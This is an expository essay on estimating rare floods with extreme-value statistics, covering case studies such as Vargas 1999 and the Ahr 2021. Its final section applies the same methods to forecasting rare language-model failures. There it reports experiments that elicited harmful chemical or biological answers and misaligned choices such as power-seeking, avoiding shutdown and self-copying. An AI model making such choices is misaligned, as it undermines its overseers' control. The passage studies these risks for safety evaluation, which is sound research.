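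In December 2015, Storm Desmond brought a flood of about 1,690 cubic meters per second. It overwhelmed defenses that the city had completed five years earlier to withstand the 200-year flood. Before the storm, the Bayesian model would have put the return period of such a flood at 665 years, with an interval from 139 to more than 10,000. When Parkes and Demeritt added the new flood, the estimate fell to 322 years, with an interval from 84 to 3,920, and the flow they had estimated as the 100-year flood became the 75-year flood.

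The two largest floods since 1800 came within 11 years of each other. If every year had the same flood risk, the chance that both would fall in the last 12 years of the record would be about 0.3 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it was calculated only after someone noticed the coincidence, but it still gives some reason to doubt that the risk has stayed constant. Parkes and Demeritt say the record is consistent with extreme floods becoming more frequent, but that changes in the channel and natural climate cycles make the cause hard to identify. If the risk has risen, including the 19th century's years with few large floods makes today's estimate too low.

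### Evidence from sediment and trees

Paleoflood hydrology is the study of floods that happened before anyone could observe or measure them. *Hydrologic Hazard Curve Estimating Procedures* (Swain, England and colleagues, 2004) describes its use by the Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal agency that owns more than 350 storage dams in the western states. The bureau's investigators look for sediment that settled out of floodwater, lines of silt, bars of boulders and gravel, scars on trees and unusual tree rings. This evidence can often make a flood record in the West 10 to 100 times longer.

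The absence of a flood is sometimes the most useful evidence. If a terrace above a river shows no sign of flooding since it formed, every year since then counts as a year in which the river's peak stayed below it. The calculation is the same as for a language model test with no failures. A terrace that has stayed dry for 4,000 years has a yearly chance of flooding below about 3/4,000, or 1 in 1,300, with 95 percent confidence. However, an investigator who overlooks the traces of a flood will count that year as dry.

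Using this evidence to estimate very rare floods has given mixed results. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Flood-Frequency Estimation for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities* (2020) examines floods with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or less at five sites. For the Red River at Winnipeg, paleoflood data seemed necessary for any reasonable estimate. On two creeks in South Dakota, the data helped put one exceptionally large gauged flood in context, but the confidence intervals for very rare floods were still enormous.

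On the Escalante River in Utah, adding paleofloods could even increase the uncertainty, because the old floods were much larger than any the gauge had recorded. A record without large floods suggests a light tail, which gives a narrow interval. Once much larger floods are found, the wider interval better reflects the real uncertainty. At Carlisle, the interval narrowed because none of the old floods was as large as one the gauge had already recorded.

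The U.S. Geological Survey also warns that many rivers violate stationarity to some degree, and that hydrologists have not agreed on how to estimate floods on those rivers. This matters more with longer records, because a hydrologist who goes back thousands of years to reduce sampling error has to assume that the river and its climate stayed roughly the same throughout.

### How far each kind of data can go

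In 1999, a workshop sponsored by Reclamation drew up limits on how rare a flood each kind of data can support. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019) still uses them:

| Data | Typical limit (chance per year) | Optimal limit (chance per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Streamflow at the site | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Regional streamflow | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Streamflow and paleofloods at the site | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
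| Regional precipitation | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Regional streamflow and regional paleofloods | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Several kinds of regional data together, extrapolated | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The typical limits apply to the data that most sites have, and the optimal limits apply to the best data expected in the western United States. *Technical Basis for Extending Flood Frequency Curves Beyond Current Consensus Limits* (Neff and Wright, 2022) lists 1 in 500 as the optimal limit for streamflow at a single site, but its text gives 1 in 200.

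Swain and colleagues give the reasons for these limits. Western streamgages rarely have more than 100 years of data, and the usual rule allows extrapolation to twice the record length, which gives 1 in 200. A more typical record of 50 years gives 1 in 100. For regional streamflow, the limit depends on the number of gauges, the length of their records and how independent they are. The limit for paleoflood data from a single site is 1 in 10,000 because the climate was too different more than 10,000 years ago. Regional precipitation data have the same limit because it is hard to collect enough independent rainfall records in mountainous country. The limit in the last row is based only on judgment.

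The table's limits are conventions, and none guarantees a particular accuracy. They do follow a sensible principle, though, because they rise as the data increase while the extrapolation ratio stays small. The ratio is 2 for a single gauge and about 4 for the regional paleoflood row, where the typical limit of 1 in 15,000 assumes a record of about 4,000 years. The ratio between a billion queries and 3,000 prompts is about 330,000, far larger than any in the table.

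The Bureau of Reclamation says that estimates far beyond the data cannot be verified, because the data are the only thing to check them against. Pooling many rivers made it possible to test estimates of the 100-year flood, but it doesn't help with much rarer floods. If hydrologists estimated the 1-in-10-million flood at 350 dams and then watched all of them for a century, they would have 35,000 dam-years of observations. Even if such floods were 100 times as frequent as estimated, there would be a 70 percent chance of seeing none.

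Dam owners want the estimates anyway, because a dam failure can kill many people. Koutsoyiannis calculates that to keep the risk of overtopping to 1 percent over 100 years, a dam's design flood needs a return period of about 10,000 years. An agency with hundreds of dams needs an even longer return period, because if each of Reclamation's 350 dams could withstand only its own 10,000-year flood, one of them would face a larger flood about every 29 years on average.

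Since 1995, Reclamation has also judged dams by the probability of failure and the number of deaths that would follow, across the full range of possible floods. An assessment that stopped at 1 in 100,000, the table's most generous limit, would leave out any risk from larger floods. Swain and colleagues therefore want flood curves that extend to a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million. They admit that such floods "border on the unknowable" and that nobody can quantify the uncertainty.

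In Reclamation's quickest method, hydrologists typically estimate floods rarer than the 100-year flood by drawing a line through only two points, the 100-year estimate and the midpoint of the paleoflood evidence, and extending it. An outside reviewer, George Kuczera, listed the extrapolation and the lack of confidence intervals among the method's main weaknesses. Swain and colleagues present the method as a first step, and more detailed studies add models of rainfall and runoff.

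When a curve rises above the probable maximum flood, Reclamation uses that flood as the upper limit. Engineers calculate this flood from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions they consider reasonably possible. About two-thirds of Reclamation's dams can safely pass it, and those dams often need no further flood study.

This ceiling is also an estimate. The rainfall used to calculate it is usually based on the most humid air observed in at least 50 years, and Koutsoyiannis notes that 100 or 200 years of observations would have included more humid air. The US National Research Council has put the return periods of such "maximum" rainfalls at roughly 100,000 to a billion years. If the true return period for a dam is near the lower end, the ceiling could make the estimates too low for much of the range between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million.

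## Documented failures of flood estimates

A few places have had storms or floods so large that they looked practically impossible from earlier data, and statisticians have gone back to the old records to find out why. In Venezuela, the usual distribution had too light a tail. In Germany, officials had left a recorded earlier flood, about as large as the new one, out of the calculation.

### A tail that was too light: Vargas, 1999

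In December 1999, extreme rain devastated the coast of Vargas, Venezuela, and killed an estimated 30,000 people. On December 15, the rain gauge at Maiquetía airport measured 410 millimeters, almost three times the highest daily total since its record began in 1951. A Gumbel distribution fitted to the yearly maxima before 1999 gives such a day a return period of 17.6 million years.

Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, asked whether a better analysis of the same record would have given some warning. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, then extended the work. None of the estimates in this table uses data from the disaster itself:

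| Model | Data | Return period of 410 mm in a day (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, best-fitting parameters | Yearly maxima | 17,600,000 |
| Gumbel, averaged over plausible parameters | Yearly maxima | 2,170,000 |
| GEV, best-fitting parameters | Yearly maxima | 4,280 |
| GEV, averaged over plausible parameters | Yearly maxima | 660 |
| GEV, averaged, no seasons | All days of heavy rain | 260 |
| GEV, averaged, two seasons | All days of heavy rain | 130 |

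(The averaged figures are expected probabilities, converted into return periods.)

Most of the difference comes from estimating the shape parameter from the data instead of fixing it at zero, which cuts the return period by a factor of about 4,100. Allowing for uncertainty in the parameters, using daily data and separating the seasons together cut it by a further factor of 33. With a return period of 130 years, the chance of at least one such day in 50 years is 32 percent, which agrees with Coles and Pericchi's figure of about one in three.

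The statisticians chose these models knowing what had happened, so it is reasonable to suspect that hindsight influenced them. Sisson and colleagues tested one of the choices by estimating the number of seasons from the pre-1999 data. Two seasons had a probability of 87 percent, three had 12 percent, and a single season had almost none. Estimating the number of seasons this way hardly changed the return period.

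A bigger worry is that the same approach makes almost any disaster look more plausible. Sisson and colleagues also applied it to 35 years of rainfall at the airport in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where no comparable storm had occurred. They estimated the 1,000-year daily rainfall at 312 millimeters with a Gumbel distribution and 1,404 millimeters with a GEV averaged over its parameters. Hydrologists told them that amounts as large as the second estimate might be physically unrealistic. Sisson and colleagues admit that it is easy to recommend a method that usually gives higher estimates, but that the engineers who design the structures can't always afford it.

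Vargas is therefore good evidence against using the Gumbel distribution by default, but weaker evidence that 130 years is correct. The Gumbel distribution failed similarly at Lake Managua in Nicaragua. In 1998, Hurricane Mitch sent more than twice as much water into the lake as any earlier storm on record. A Gumbel distribution fitted to the earlier data gives that volume a return period of about 824,000 years, while a GEV gives 916 years. In an earlier report, analysts had noticed that the Gumbel distribution fitted the lake's record poorly, and they deleted the smaller observations until the fit looked reasonable.

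### Two large floods on the American River

Sacramento, California, has built levees since 1850, and since 1956 Folsom Dam has also held back floods on the American River above the city. The flow record used for planning begins in 1905. In 1986, the river had its largest flood on record, with an average flow of 166,000 cubic feet per second over three days. The flood of January 1997 was almost as large, at 164,250. (Both figures are corrected for the water held back by dams.)

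The US Army Corps of Engineers then revised its frequency curve for the first time since 1986. According to the National Research Council's *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999), the new curve made large floods appreciably more likely than the Corps had thought. The Corps now put the 100-year three-day flow at 215,000 cubic feet per second. By that estimate, Sacramento's levees no longer protected it from the 100-year flood, and the government imposed building restrictions in most of the city's flood-prone areas.

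The Corps asked the National Research Council for an independent review. The council's committee added the years from 1848 to 1904 to the record, including a flood in 1862 that it estimated at 147,000 cubic feet per second. This lowered the estimated 100-year flow to 185,000 cubic feet per second, with a 90 percent interval from 131,000 to 257,000. The Corps' "100-year flood" has a return period of about 160 years on the committee's curve.

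Two such floods in 11 years are weaker evidence that the river has changed than they seem. On the committee's curve, each was roughly a 70-year flood, so a 93-year record should contain about 1.3 floods of that size on average. The committee fitted the curve to data that included both floods, which makes them look less rare. If two floods fall in random years of a 93-year record, there is a 22 percent chance that they come within 11 years of each other. The committee was more concerned that the river had many more large floods after 1950 than before, and could not tell whether human activity or natural variation was responsible.

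A federal team's *Watershed Hydrology Assessment for the Guadalupe River Basin* (2019) describes the same problem in Texas. The town of Wimberley had three floods above 70,000 cubic feet per second in the 70 years before 1998, and five in the two decades after. The older flood maps for the area used records that ended in 1992.

The available data could not have settled the argument over the American River. The Corps' and the committee's estimates differ by 30,000 cubic feet per second, and the committee's uncertainty interval is more than four times as wide as that difference. But government rules required a single number, and the choice between the two could determine whether people were allowed to build. The National Research Council concluded that the evidence was about equal for putting the disputed areas inside or outside the 100-year floodplain. It pointed out that wrongly putting them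 inside would only lead to unnecessary building restrictions, whereas wrongly leaving them outside could delay flood protection until a catastrophe.

### Old floods left out: the Ahr, 2021

In July 2021, a flood on the Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine, killed 134 people. It destroyed the gauge at Altenahr before the water peaked, so researchers later estimated the peak flow from flood marks, at 1,000 to 1,200 cubic meters per second. The highest flow previously measured there was 236, in June 2016. The official estimate of the 100-year flood was 241, according to *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), in the district yearbook, the Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler.

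The Ahr had flooded on a similar scale before July 2021. In 2014, two geographers published estimates of its historical floods, using old flood marks and reconstructed cross-sections of the valley. Their work implies a flow at Altenahr of about 1,090 cubic meters per second in 1804, with a range of 850 to 1,440, and about 500 in 1910. Officials left these floods out of the 100-year estimate because the continuous record starts only in 1946, as Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues explain in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (2023).

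Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, calculated what difference the old floods would have made. They first fitted a GEV to the 74 annual peaks from 1946 to 2019. They then extended the record back with five old floods and filled the years between them by resampling smaller measured peaks. Neither fit used the 2021 flood, which they assumed was as large as the one in 1804. Flows are in cubic meters per second:

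| | Gauge record only | With old floods (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flood | 227 | 315 (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year flood | 322 | 609 (465 to 795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood (years) | More than 100 million | 8,663 (2,645 to 58,731) |

The GEV distribution fitted the gauge record very well, but the fitted curve made the 2021 flood a 100-million-year event. Checking only the fit would not have revealed the problem. The GEV family can represent heavy tails, but that did not help here because the 74 years of measurements showed no sign of one.

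Officials also published a map of an "extreme" flood, and on the Ahr they calculated its flow by multiplying the 100-year flood of 241 cubic meters per second by 1.26. The result, 304 cubic meters per second, is lower than the revised 100-year flood. The map showed little danger to built-up areas in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 people who died had lived. When Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated the flood of 1804 with a hydraulic model, the flooded area came close to that of 2021. They recommend showing the largest reliably documented flood on such maps. This would have been the simplest improvement, since it doesn't require choosing a distribution or estimating a return period. They add that nobody knows whether better maps would have changed the outcome.

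Even the revised return period looks too long. If a flood of this size came once every 8,663 years on average, the chance of another in the 217 years after 1804 would be only 2.5 percent. The sediments also suggest that big floods are more frequent than that. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events during the last 1500 years* identifies deposits from 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from an unknown flood around the sixth century. That is roughly one flood every 400 years, although the 1910 flood was only about half the size of the other two modern ones, and erosion may have removed traces of other floods.

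### Mixed populations

Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the GEV fails on the Ahr because the river has two kinds of flood. Most of its annual peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in June or July. A single curve fitted to all the peaks mostly describes winter floods, since there are many more of them.

An invented river shows how large the error can be. Its winter floods follow a Gumbel distribution with μ = 1,000 and β = 200. In one year out of 50, on average, it also has a violent summer storm, and the floods from these storms follow a Gumbel distribution with μ = 1,500 and β = 800. The year's peak stays below a flow x only if both the winter flood and any summer flood do, so

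F(x) = F_winter(x) × (1 − 0.02 × (1 − F_summer(x)))

This gives the following return periods:

| Flow | Return period from winter floods alone (years) | True return period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,450 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,920 | 100 | 53 |
| 2,380 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 4,000 | 3,300,000 | 1,200 |

The summer storms hardly affect the 10-year flood, but they cause nearly all of the floods above 2,500. A 50-year record has a 36 percent chance of containing no summer storms. The winter curve would then fit the record well but underestimate how often a flow of 4,000 occurs by a factor of nearly 3,000.

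The remedy is to analyze floods from each cause separately. The Corps left snowmelt floods out of its American River analysis for this reason, and the two-season model for Vargas applies the same idea. But separating the causes leaves few data on the rare one, which matters most for the tail. The Ahr gauge had recorded only one large summer flood in 74 years, so analysts needed the old floods both to identify the second population and to estimate it.

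### Measuring a flood beyond the rating curve

Hydrologists use a rating curve to convert the water level at a gauge into a flow. To draw the curve, they measure the flow directly at various water levels. Very high water is dangerous to measure and rarely lasts long, so they often have to extend the curve beyond the highest measurement.

A common formula for a rating curve is

Q = a(h − h₀)^b

where Q is the flow, h is the water level and h₀ is the level at which flow stops. Suppose that two curves agree when the water is 5 meters deep, but one has an exponent b of 1.7 and the other 2.0. When the water is 10 meters deep, the second gives a flow 23 percent higher. The true error may be larger, because the river may have spilled over its banks, eroded its bed or piled debris against a bridge.

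*Guadalupe River Hydrologic Assessment for the July 4, 2025 Flood Event* (Pantell, 2025) estimates return periods for the flood in Kerr County, Texas, using flood frequencies that federal agencies had calculated beforehand. At Kerrville, extending the rating curve gives a flow of 220,000 cubic feet per second and a return period of 74 years, while Pantell's computer model of the river gives 198,042 cubic feet per second and 53 years. The first flow estimate is 11 percent higher than the second, and its return period is 40 percent longer.

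Upstream at Hunt, the gauge failed while the water was still rising. Pantell's model put the flow just below the meeting of the river's two forks at 148,558 cubic feet per second, a 59-year flood. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Geological Survey later used high-water marks to estimate a peak of 314,000 cubic feet per second at Hunt. That is more than twice the modeled flow, so "59-year flood" is no longer a useful description. Pantell had warned that the assessment was preliminary, and the model's water levels near Hunt averaged more than 2 feet below the surveyed marks.

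Bose and colleagues told a reviewer that a more elaborate runoff model would not settle the question. They had no complete record of the flow at Hunt and no gauge on the south fork, so they could not calibrate such a model. The peak it produced would just be the one implied by its assumed parameters.

Extreme events often destroy the instruments that should measure them. The Ahr flood carried away its gauge, and in Venezuela extreme rain once broke the recording equipment, so the next day's extreme rain went unrecorded. The largest floods in a record are therefore usually the least accurately estimated, and they have the most influence on the tail. The reconstructed flow on the Ahr was 1,090 cubic meters per second from 746 square kilometers, or 1.46 cubic meters per second per square kilometer. Bertola and colleagues used 0.80 in their study of European megafloods, about half the height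 of their envelope curve. If both figures refer to the same stretch of river, the flood came within about 7 percent of the envelope.

### Persistent climate phases in Australia

An accurate and complete record can also mislead. *Estimating extreme flood events* (Franks, White and Gensen, 2015) describes a study of 41 gauges in New South Wales, 37 of which showed a higher flood risk after 1945. At a typical gauge, the mean annual flood roughly doubled. The risk fell again in the mid-1970s.

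These dates match a slow change in the temperature of the Pacific Ocean, called the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation, which stays in one phase for decades. During its negative phase, eastern Australia gets more of the La Niña events that bring floods. When Franks and colleagues fitted a separate log-normal distribution to each phase at the typical gauge, the 100-year flood was about 2.5 times as large in the negative phase as in the positive phase. A hydrologist who had only the records from before 1945 could have made a reasonable estimate for those years, but it would have been too low for the next three decades.

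To measure how much this affects estimates in general, Franks and colleagues used a reconstruction of the oscillation's phases from before modern measurements. They simulated 10,000 flood records for each of several lengths, drawing each year's flood from the distribution for that year's phase. With 30 years of data, the estimate of the 100-year flood had a 10 percent chance of being wrong by more than a factor of three. With 150 years, it had a 10 percent chance of being wrong by more than a factor of two. By the square-root rule, five times as much data should have reduced the factor of three to about 1.6. The error shrinks more slowly because each phase lasts for decades, so 150 years contain only a few phases.

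The simulation assumes that the oscillation affected floods in earlier centuries as it did in the 20th. Franks and colleagues accept that this may be wrong. But the doubling at many gauges does not depend on that assumption, and it is enough to show that 30 consecutive years can be a poor sample of a river's long-run behavior.

### The dispute over stationarity

In 2008, the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". Stationarity was water managers' assumption that rivers vary within a fixed range, which a long enough record will reveal. They argued that global warming is changing rainfall, evaporation and river flow, so the old range no longer describes the future. They wanted planners to use models in which the probabilities change over time, guided by climate projections.

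Demetris Koutsoyiannis and Alberto Montanari replied in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015) that stationarity is a property of mathematical models, so a change in a river can't refute it. A stationary model can produce wet and dry spells that last for decades if it allows successive years to resemble each other. A nonstationary model needs a formula for how the distribution will change in the future. A hydrologist who gets that formula by fitting a trend to the past treats natural variation as predictable, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

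At the typical Australian gauge, a trend line fitted in 1975 to the floods since 1920 would have sloped steeply upward. A line fitted to the years from 1945 to 1998 slopes steeply downward, and over the whole period from 1920 to 2000 there is no trend. A standard test finds both shorter trends statistically significant. Franks and colleagues applied this test to 30-year records they had simulated for rivers with no long-term trend. It found a trend at the 5 percent significance level in about 20 percent of the records, four times as often as it should.

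Milly and colleagues' case depends less on trends in flood records, because warming has a known physical cause. Each degree of warming lets the air hold about 7 percent more moisture. Ludwig and colleagues simulated the July 2021 storm in a climate two degrees warmer and found 18 percent more rain over the area, which raised the flood peak at Altenahr by 39 percent. If all large floods on the Ahr grew by that much, the revised 100-year flood of 315 cubic meters per second would come about every 33 years. However, this estimate is based on one storm and one set of models. Ludwig and colleagues also cite a study which found that past warming had made such an event between 1.2 and 9 times as likely, so planners know that the risk has risen but have little idea by how much.

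Koutsoyiannis and Montanari are right to object to trends fitted to short flood records. But their objection is much weaker when the change is predicted from physics, and they accept nonstationary models where a known mechanism makes the change predictable. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether climate models can predict local floods well enough to be useful.

Both positions imply that the usual formulas, which treat years as independent draws from one distribution, understate the uncertainty. The National Research Council's committee reached the same conclusion about the American River. The committee left out 3,500 years of paleoflood evidence, partly because it doubted that the climate had been stable enough.

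### Why a surprise alone proves little

People investigate flood estimates mostly after disasters, so a list of documented failures can't show how often estimates fail. John Nielsen-Gammon, the Texas state climatologist, told Axios that several 100-year floods should happen every year because there are many places where they can occur (*Understanding what a 100-year flood really means*, 2025).

Suppose that a country has 5,000 gauges on independent rivers, and that every estimate is exactly right. The expected number of sites with a flood above the 100-year level is 5,000 × 0.01, or 50 a year. The standard deviation is about 7, so most years would have between 36 and 64. Rarer floods would also turn up regularly:

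| Return period (years) | Expected number of sites per year | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | Nearly 100 percent |
| 1,000 | 5 | Nearly 100 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | Nearly 100 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 10 percent |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.1 percent |

A flood with a return period of 8,663 years somewhere in a large country is not surprising, so the 2021 flood alone can't refute the revised curve for the Ahr. The 1804 flood is better evidence against it. The curve from the gauge record gives the 2021 flood a return period of more than 100 million years, which is almost certainly wrong even after allowing for the thousands of other rivers that might have flooded instead. The Gumbel estimate for Vargas also fails after a similar allowance, though less decisively, because the chance of a 17.6-million-year event among 15,000 rain gauges with 50 years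 of data each is about 4 percent.

The Guadalupe flood shows that people can also select the most striking place within a single event. A newspaper could accurately report very different rarities for this flood, depending on the location it chose. Pantell estimates that it was a 12-year flood on the north fork, a more than 1,000-year flood on the south fork, and about a 27- to 36-year flood farther downstream at Comfort. The Association of State Floodplain Managers notes in *Let's Keep Our Most Precious Land Uses Out of the 1,000-Year Floodplain* that the peak at Comfort was only the third highest at that gauge.

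Estimates that are too high almost never make the news, because no disaster reveals them. Countryman and Tustison, in *How to Extrapolate Frequency Curves*, showed how common they might be. They assumed a true flood-frequency curve for the American River that flattened toward the largest flood they considered physically possible. They generated 100 records of 100 years each from this curve and used the log-Pearson Type III distribution to estimate the 500-year flood from each record. The 90 percent interval lay entirely above the true value in 14 cases and entirely below it in three. In five cases, the best estimate of the 500-year flood was larger than the true 100,000-year flood. These results depend on the assumed curve, but if they are roughly right, a city that relied on this method would be more likely to build too much flood protection than too little.

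A fair test of calibration has to count both overestimates and underestimates. The analysts should fix their estimates before looking at the test floods, and choose sites by a rule that ignores what happened there. They also need many years of data, because rivers don't flood independently. If the average correlation between sites in whether they exceed their 100-year level is 0.01, the standard deviation of the yearly count among 5,000 gauges rises from 7 to about 50. The expected count is also 50, so one year's count would be nearly useless. Over 30 years, assuming the years are independent, the expected total is 1,500 with a standard deviation of about 275, which is precise enough to detect floods exceeding the "100-year" level at 1.7 times the intended rate.

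Researchers have run tests that meet most of these conditions. In the University of Texas split-record study, that rate was 1.7 percent for one of the two best methods. In 2014, Kochanek, Renard and colleagues made a similar comparison of eight methods at more than 1,000 gauges in France. They found that the Gumbel distribution underestimated floods on Mediterranean rivers, and that a GEV fitted to one river's record alone often predicted badly. Methods that combined local and regional data did better.

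Both studies tested methods on reserved data but did not check the official estimates that governments had already used for maps and levees. Those estimates also contain errors from rating curves, neglected old floods and changes to the river. Because the reserved years came from the same few decades as the years used to fit the methods, neither study could fully test for the kind of unexpected change that occurred in eastern Australia in 1945.

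## Experiments that forecast rare model failures from small samples

Hydrologists may wait decades to learn whether an estimate was right, but a language model developer can generate 100,000 queries, make a forecast from a few hundred of them and check it against the rest. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran experiments of this kind. Their method closely resembles flood frequency analysis. They rank the sampled queries by elicitation probability, fit a line to the top of the ranking, and extend it to queries rarer than any in the sample.

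### The Gumbel-tail method

Elicitation probabilities are hard to extrapolate directly, because they range over many orders of magnitude and can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p into an elicitation score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

More dangerous queries have higher scores. A probability of one in a billion has a score of −3.03, 1 percent has −1.53, 50 percent has 0.37 and 99 percent has 4.60. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

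The method assumes that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β. The survival probability S(ψ), which is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, is then

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

When ψ is large, the inner exponential is close to zero. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is nearly ε for small ε,

ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β

A graph of ln S against the score is therefore a straight line in the upper tail. One query in n scores above the level where S equals 1/n, so that level is

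ψ_n = μ + β ln n

This is the formula for a rare flood on a Gumbel curve, with n queries in place of T years. Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

−ln p_n = e^(−μ) × n^(−β)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, 10^(−β).

To fit the line, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores among the m sampled prompts. The highest gets a survival probability of about 1/m, the second about 2/m, and so on, and ordinary least squares gives the line. Suppose that with 1,000 prompts the line passes through a probability of 10^−12 at one query in 100 and 10^−9 at one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by that factor:

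| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.32 | 10^−12 |
| 1,000 | −3.03 | 10^−9 |
| 10,000 | −2.74 | 10^−6.75 (1 in 5.6 million) |
| 100,000 | −2.46 | 10^−5.06 (1 in 115,000) |

Small differences near the top of the ranking change the forecast a lot. If the one-in-1,000 probability were 10^−8.5 instead of 10^−9, its score would be only 0.06 higher, but the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about six times as large. On this line, the highest score in a sample of 1,000 typically varies by about 0.16 from one sample to the next.

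Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries, and its forecast is p_n. The behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50 percent. Its forecast is 1/n for the n at which p_n reaches the threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. They estimate it by simulation, using the sample for ordinary queries and the line for the most dangerous ones. This risk can be high even when every query looks safe. For example, 500,000 queries with a one-in-100,000 chance of failure each have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one failure together.

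### The case for a Gumbel tail

Choosing a Gumbel tail means fixing the GEV's shape parameter at zero, a choice hydrologists have often regretted. Jones and colleagues justify it partly by extreme value theory, because the maxima of many distributions converge to a Gumbel distribution. Their more specific reason is an analogy with training. As developers train a model with more computing power, its loss, the average of −ln p for the correct text, tends to fall as a power law. Picking the most dangerous of n queries is also a kind of search, and a larger n means more searching. So −ln p for the most dangerous query might also fall as a power of n, which is what the Gumbel line implies.

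The analogy is loose, because training improves a model step by step, whereas randomly drawn queries aren't affected by earlier ones. The analogy gives a reason to try the line, but only experiments can provide evidence that the line holds.

Several things could bend the line. The scores might have a heavier or lighter tail than a Gumbel distribution, and convergence can be slow, as Koutsoyiannis found for storms. With 100 prompts, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of the sample, which may not be far enough into the tail. The elicitation probability could also have a ceiling. If no query can push it above one in a thousand, the line will eventually give forecasts far above that, because the line always approaches a probability of 1. Deployment may also include a rare and dangerous kind of query that the sample missed.

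Estimating the shape parameter from the data would not help much at these sample sizes. With ten scores, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.3, and even an error of 0.1 badly distorts the estimated far tail. Jones and colleagues suggest that future work could test how well each type of extreme value distribution fits the data for each forecast.

### Forecasts checked against held-back queries

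For the misuse tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues gave these queries to two Claude models and their base versions. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this takes only a single pass through the model. They split the queries into small samples of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment, then compared each forecast with the result on the deployment queries.

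Their baseline was a log-normal fit, which assumes that −ln p has a log-normal distribution, so that the scores follow a normal one. It uses the mean and standard deviation of all the sampled scores. A second set of tests concerned misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play). The table gives the mean absolute error in base-10 logarithms, so 1 means a factor of ten:

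| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For worst-query risk in the misuse tests, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Still, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 86 percent of those that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The other 28 percent of all forecasts raised the average, and their errors must have averaged more than three orders of magnitude.

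The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method's forecasts would be too low half the time, but for safety it is better to err on the high side.

Sample size mattered more than the extrapolation ratio, as it does in flood estimates. Forecasts from 100 prompts to 10,000 queries had an average error of 2.15, while forecasts from 1,000 prompts to 90,000 queries had an average error of 1.21, although the ratios were similar (100 and 90).

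Misaligned choices were an easier test, which helps explain the small errors. Some system prompts already made the misaligned option likely, and a probability near 1 leaves little room for error on a logarithmic scale. When no sampled prompt had pushed the probability above 50 percent, the error rose to 0.19, against 0.28 for the log-normal fit. For combined scores over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. Jones and colleagues also warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

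The most realistic test counted any useful answer as a failure, instead of one fixed sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries 100 times, or 500 times if very few queries had produced a failure. Forecasts of the worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the sample as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. When the highest probability was below 50 percent in the sample but above 50 percent in deployment, the method predicted the rise above 50 percent 75 percent of the time. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, which matter because the method tends to overestimate.

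Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write test queries on a fixed budget. They chose the better model in 63 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent if they had always chosen the model that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79 percent of the time.

### Why the log-normal fit did so badly

The log-normal fit has the same flaw as a flood curve fitted mainly to ordinary years. On the Ahr, officials used a curve based largely on winter floods to estimate rare summer floods. In the log-normal fit, hundreds of harmless prompts determine the mean and standard deviation, and the normal distribution's thin tail then sets the forecast for rare failures.

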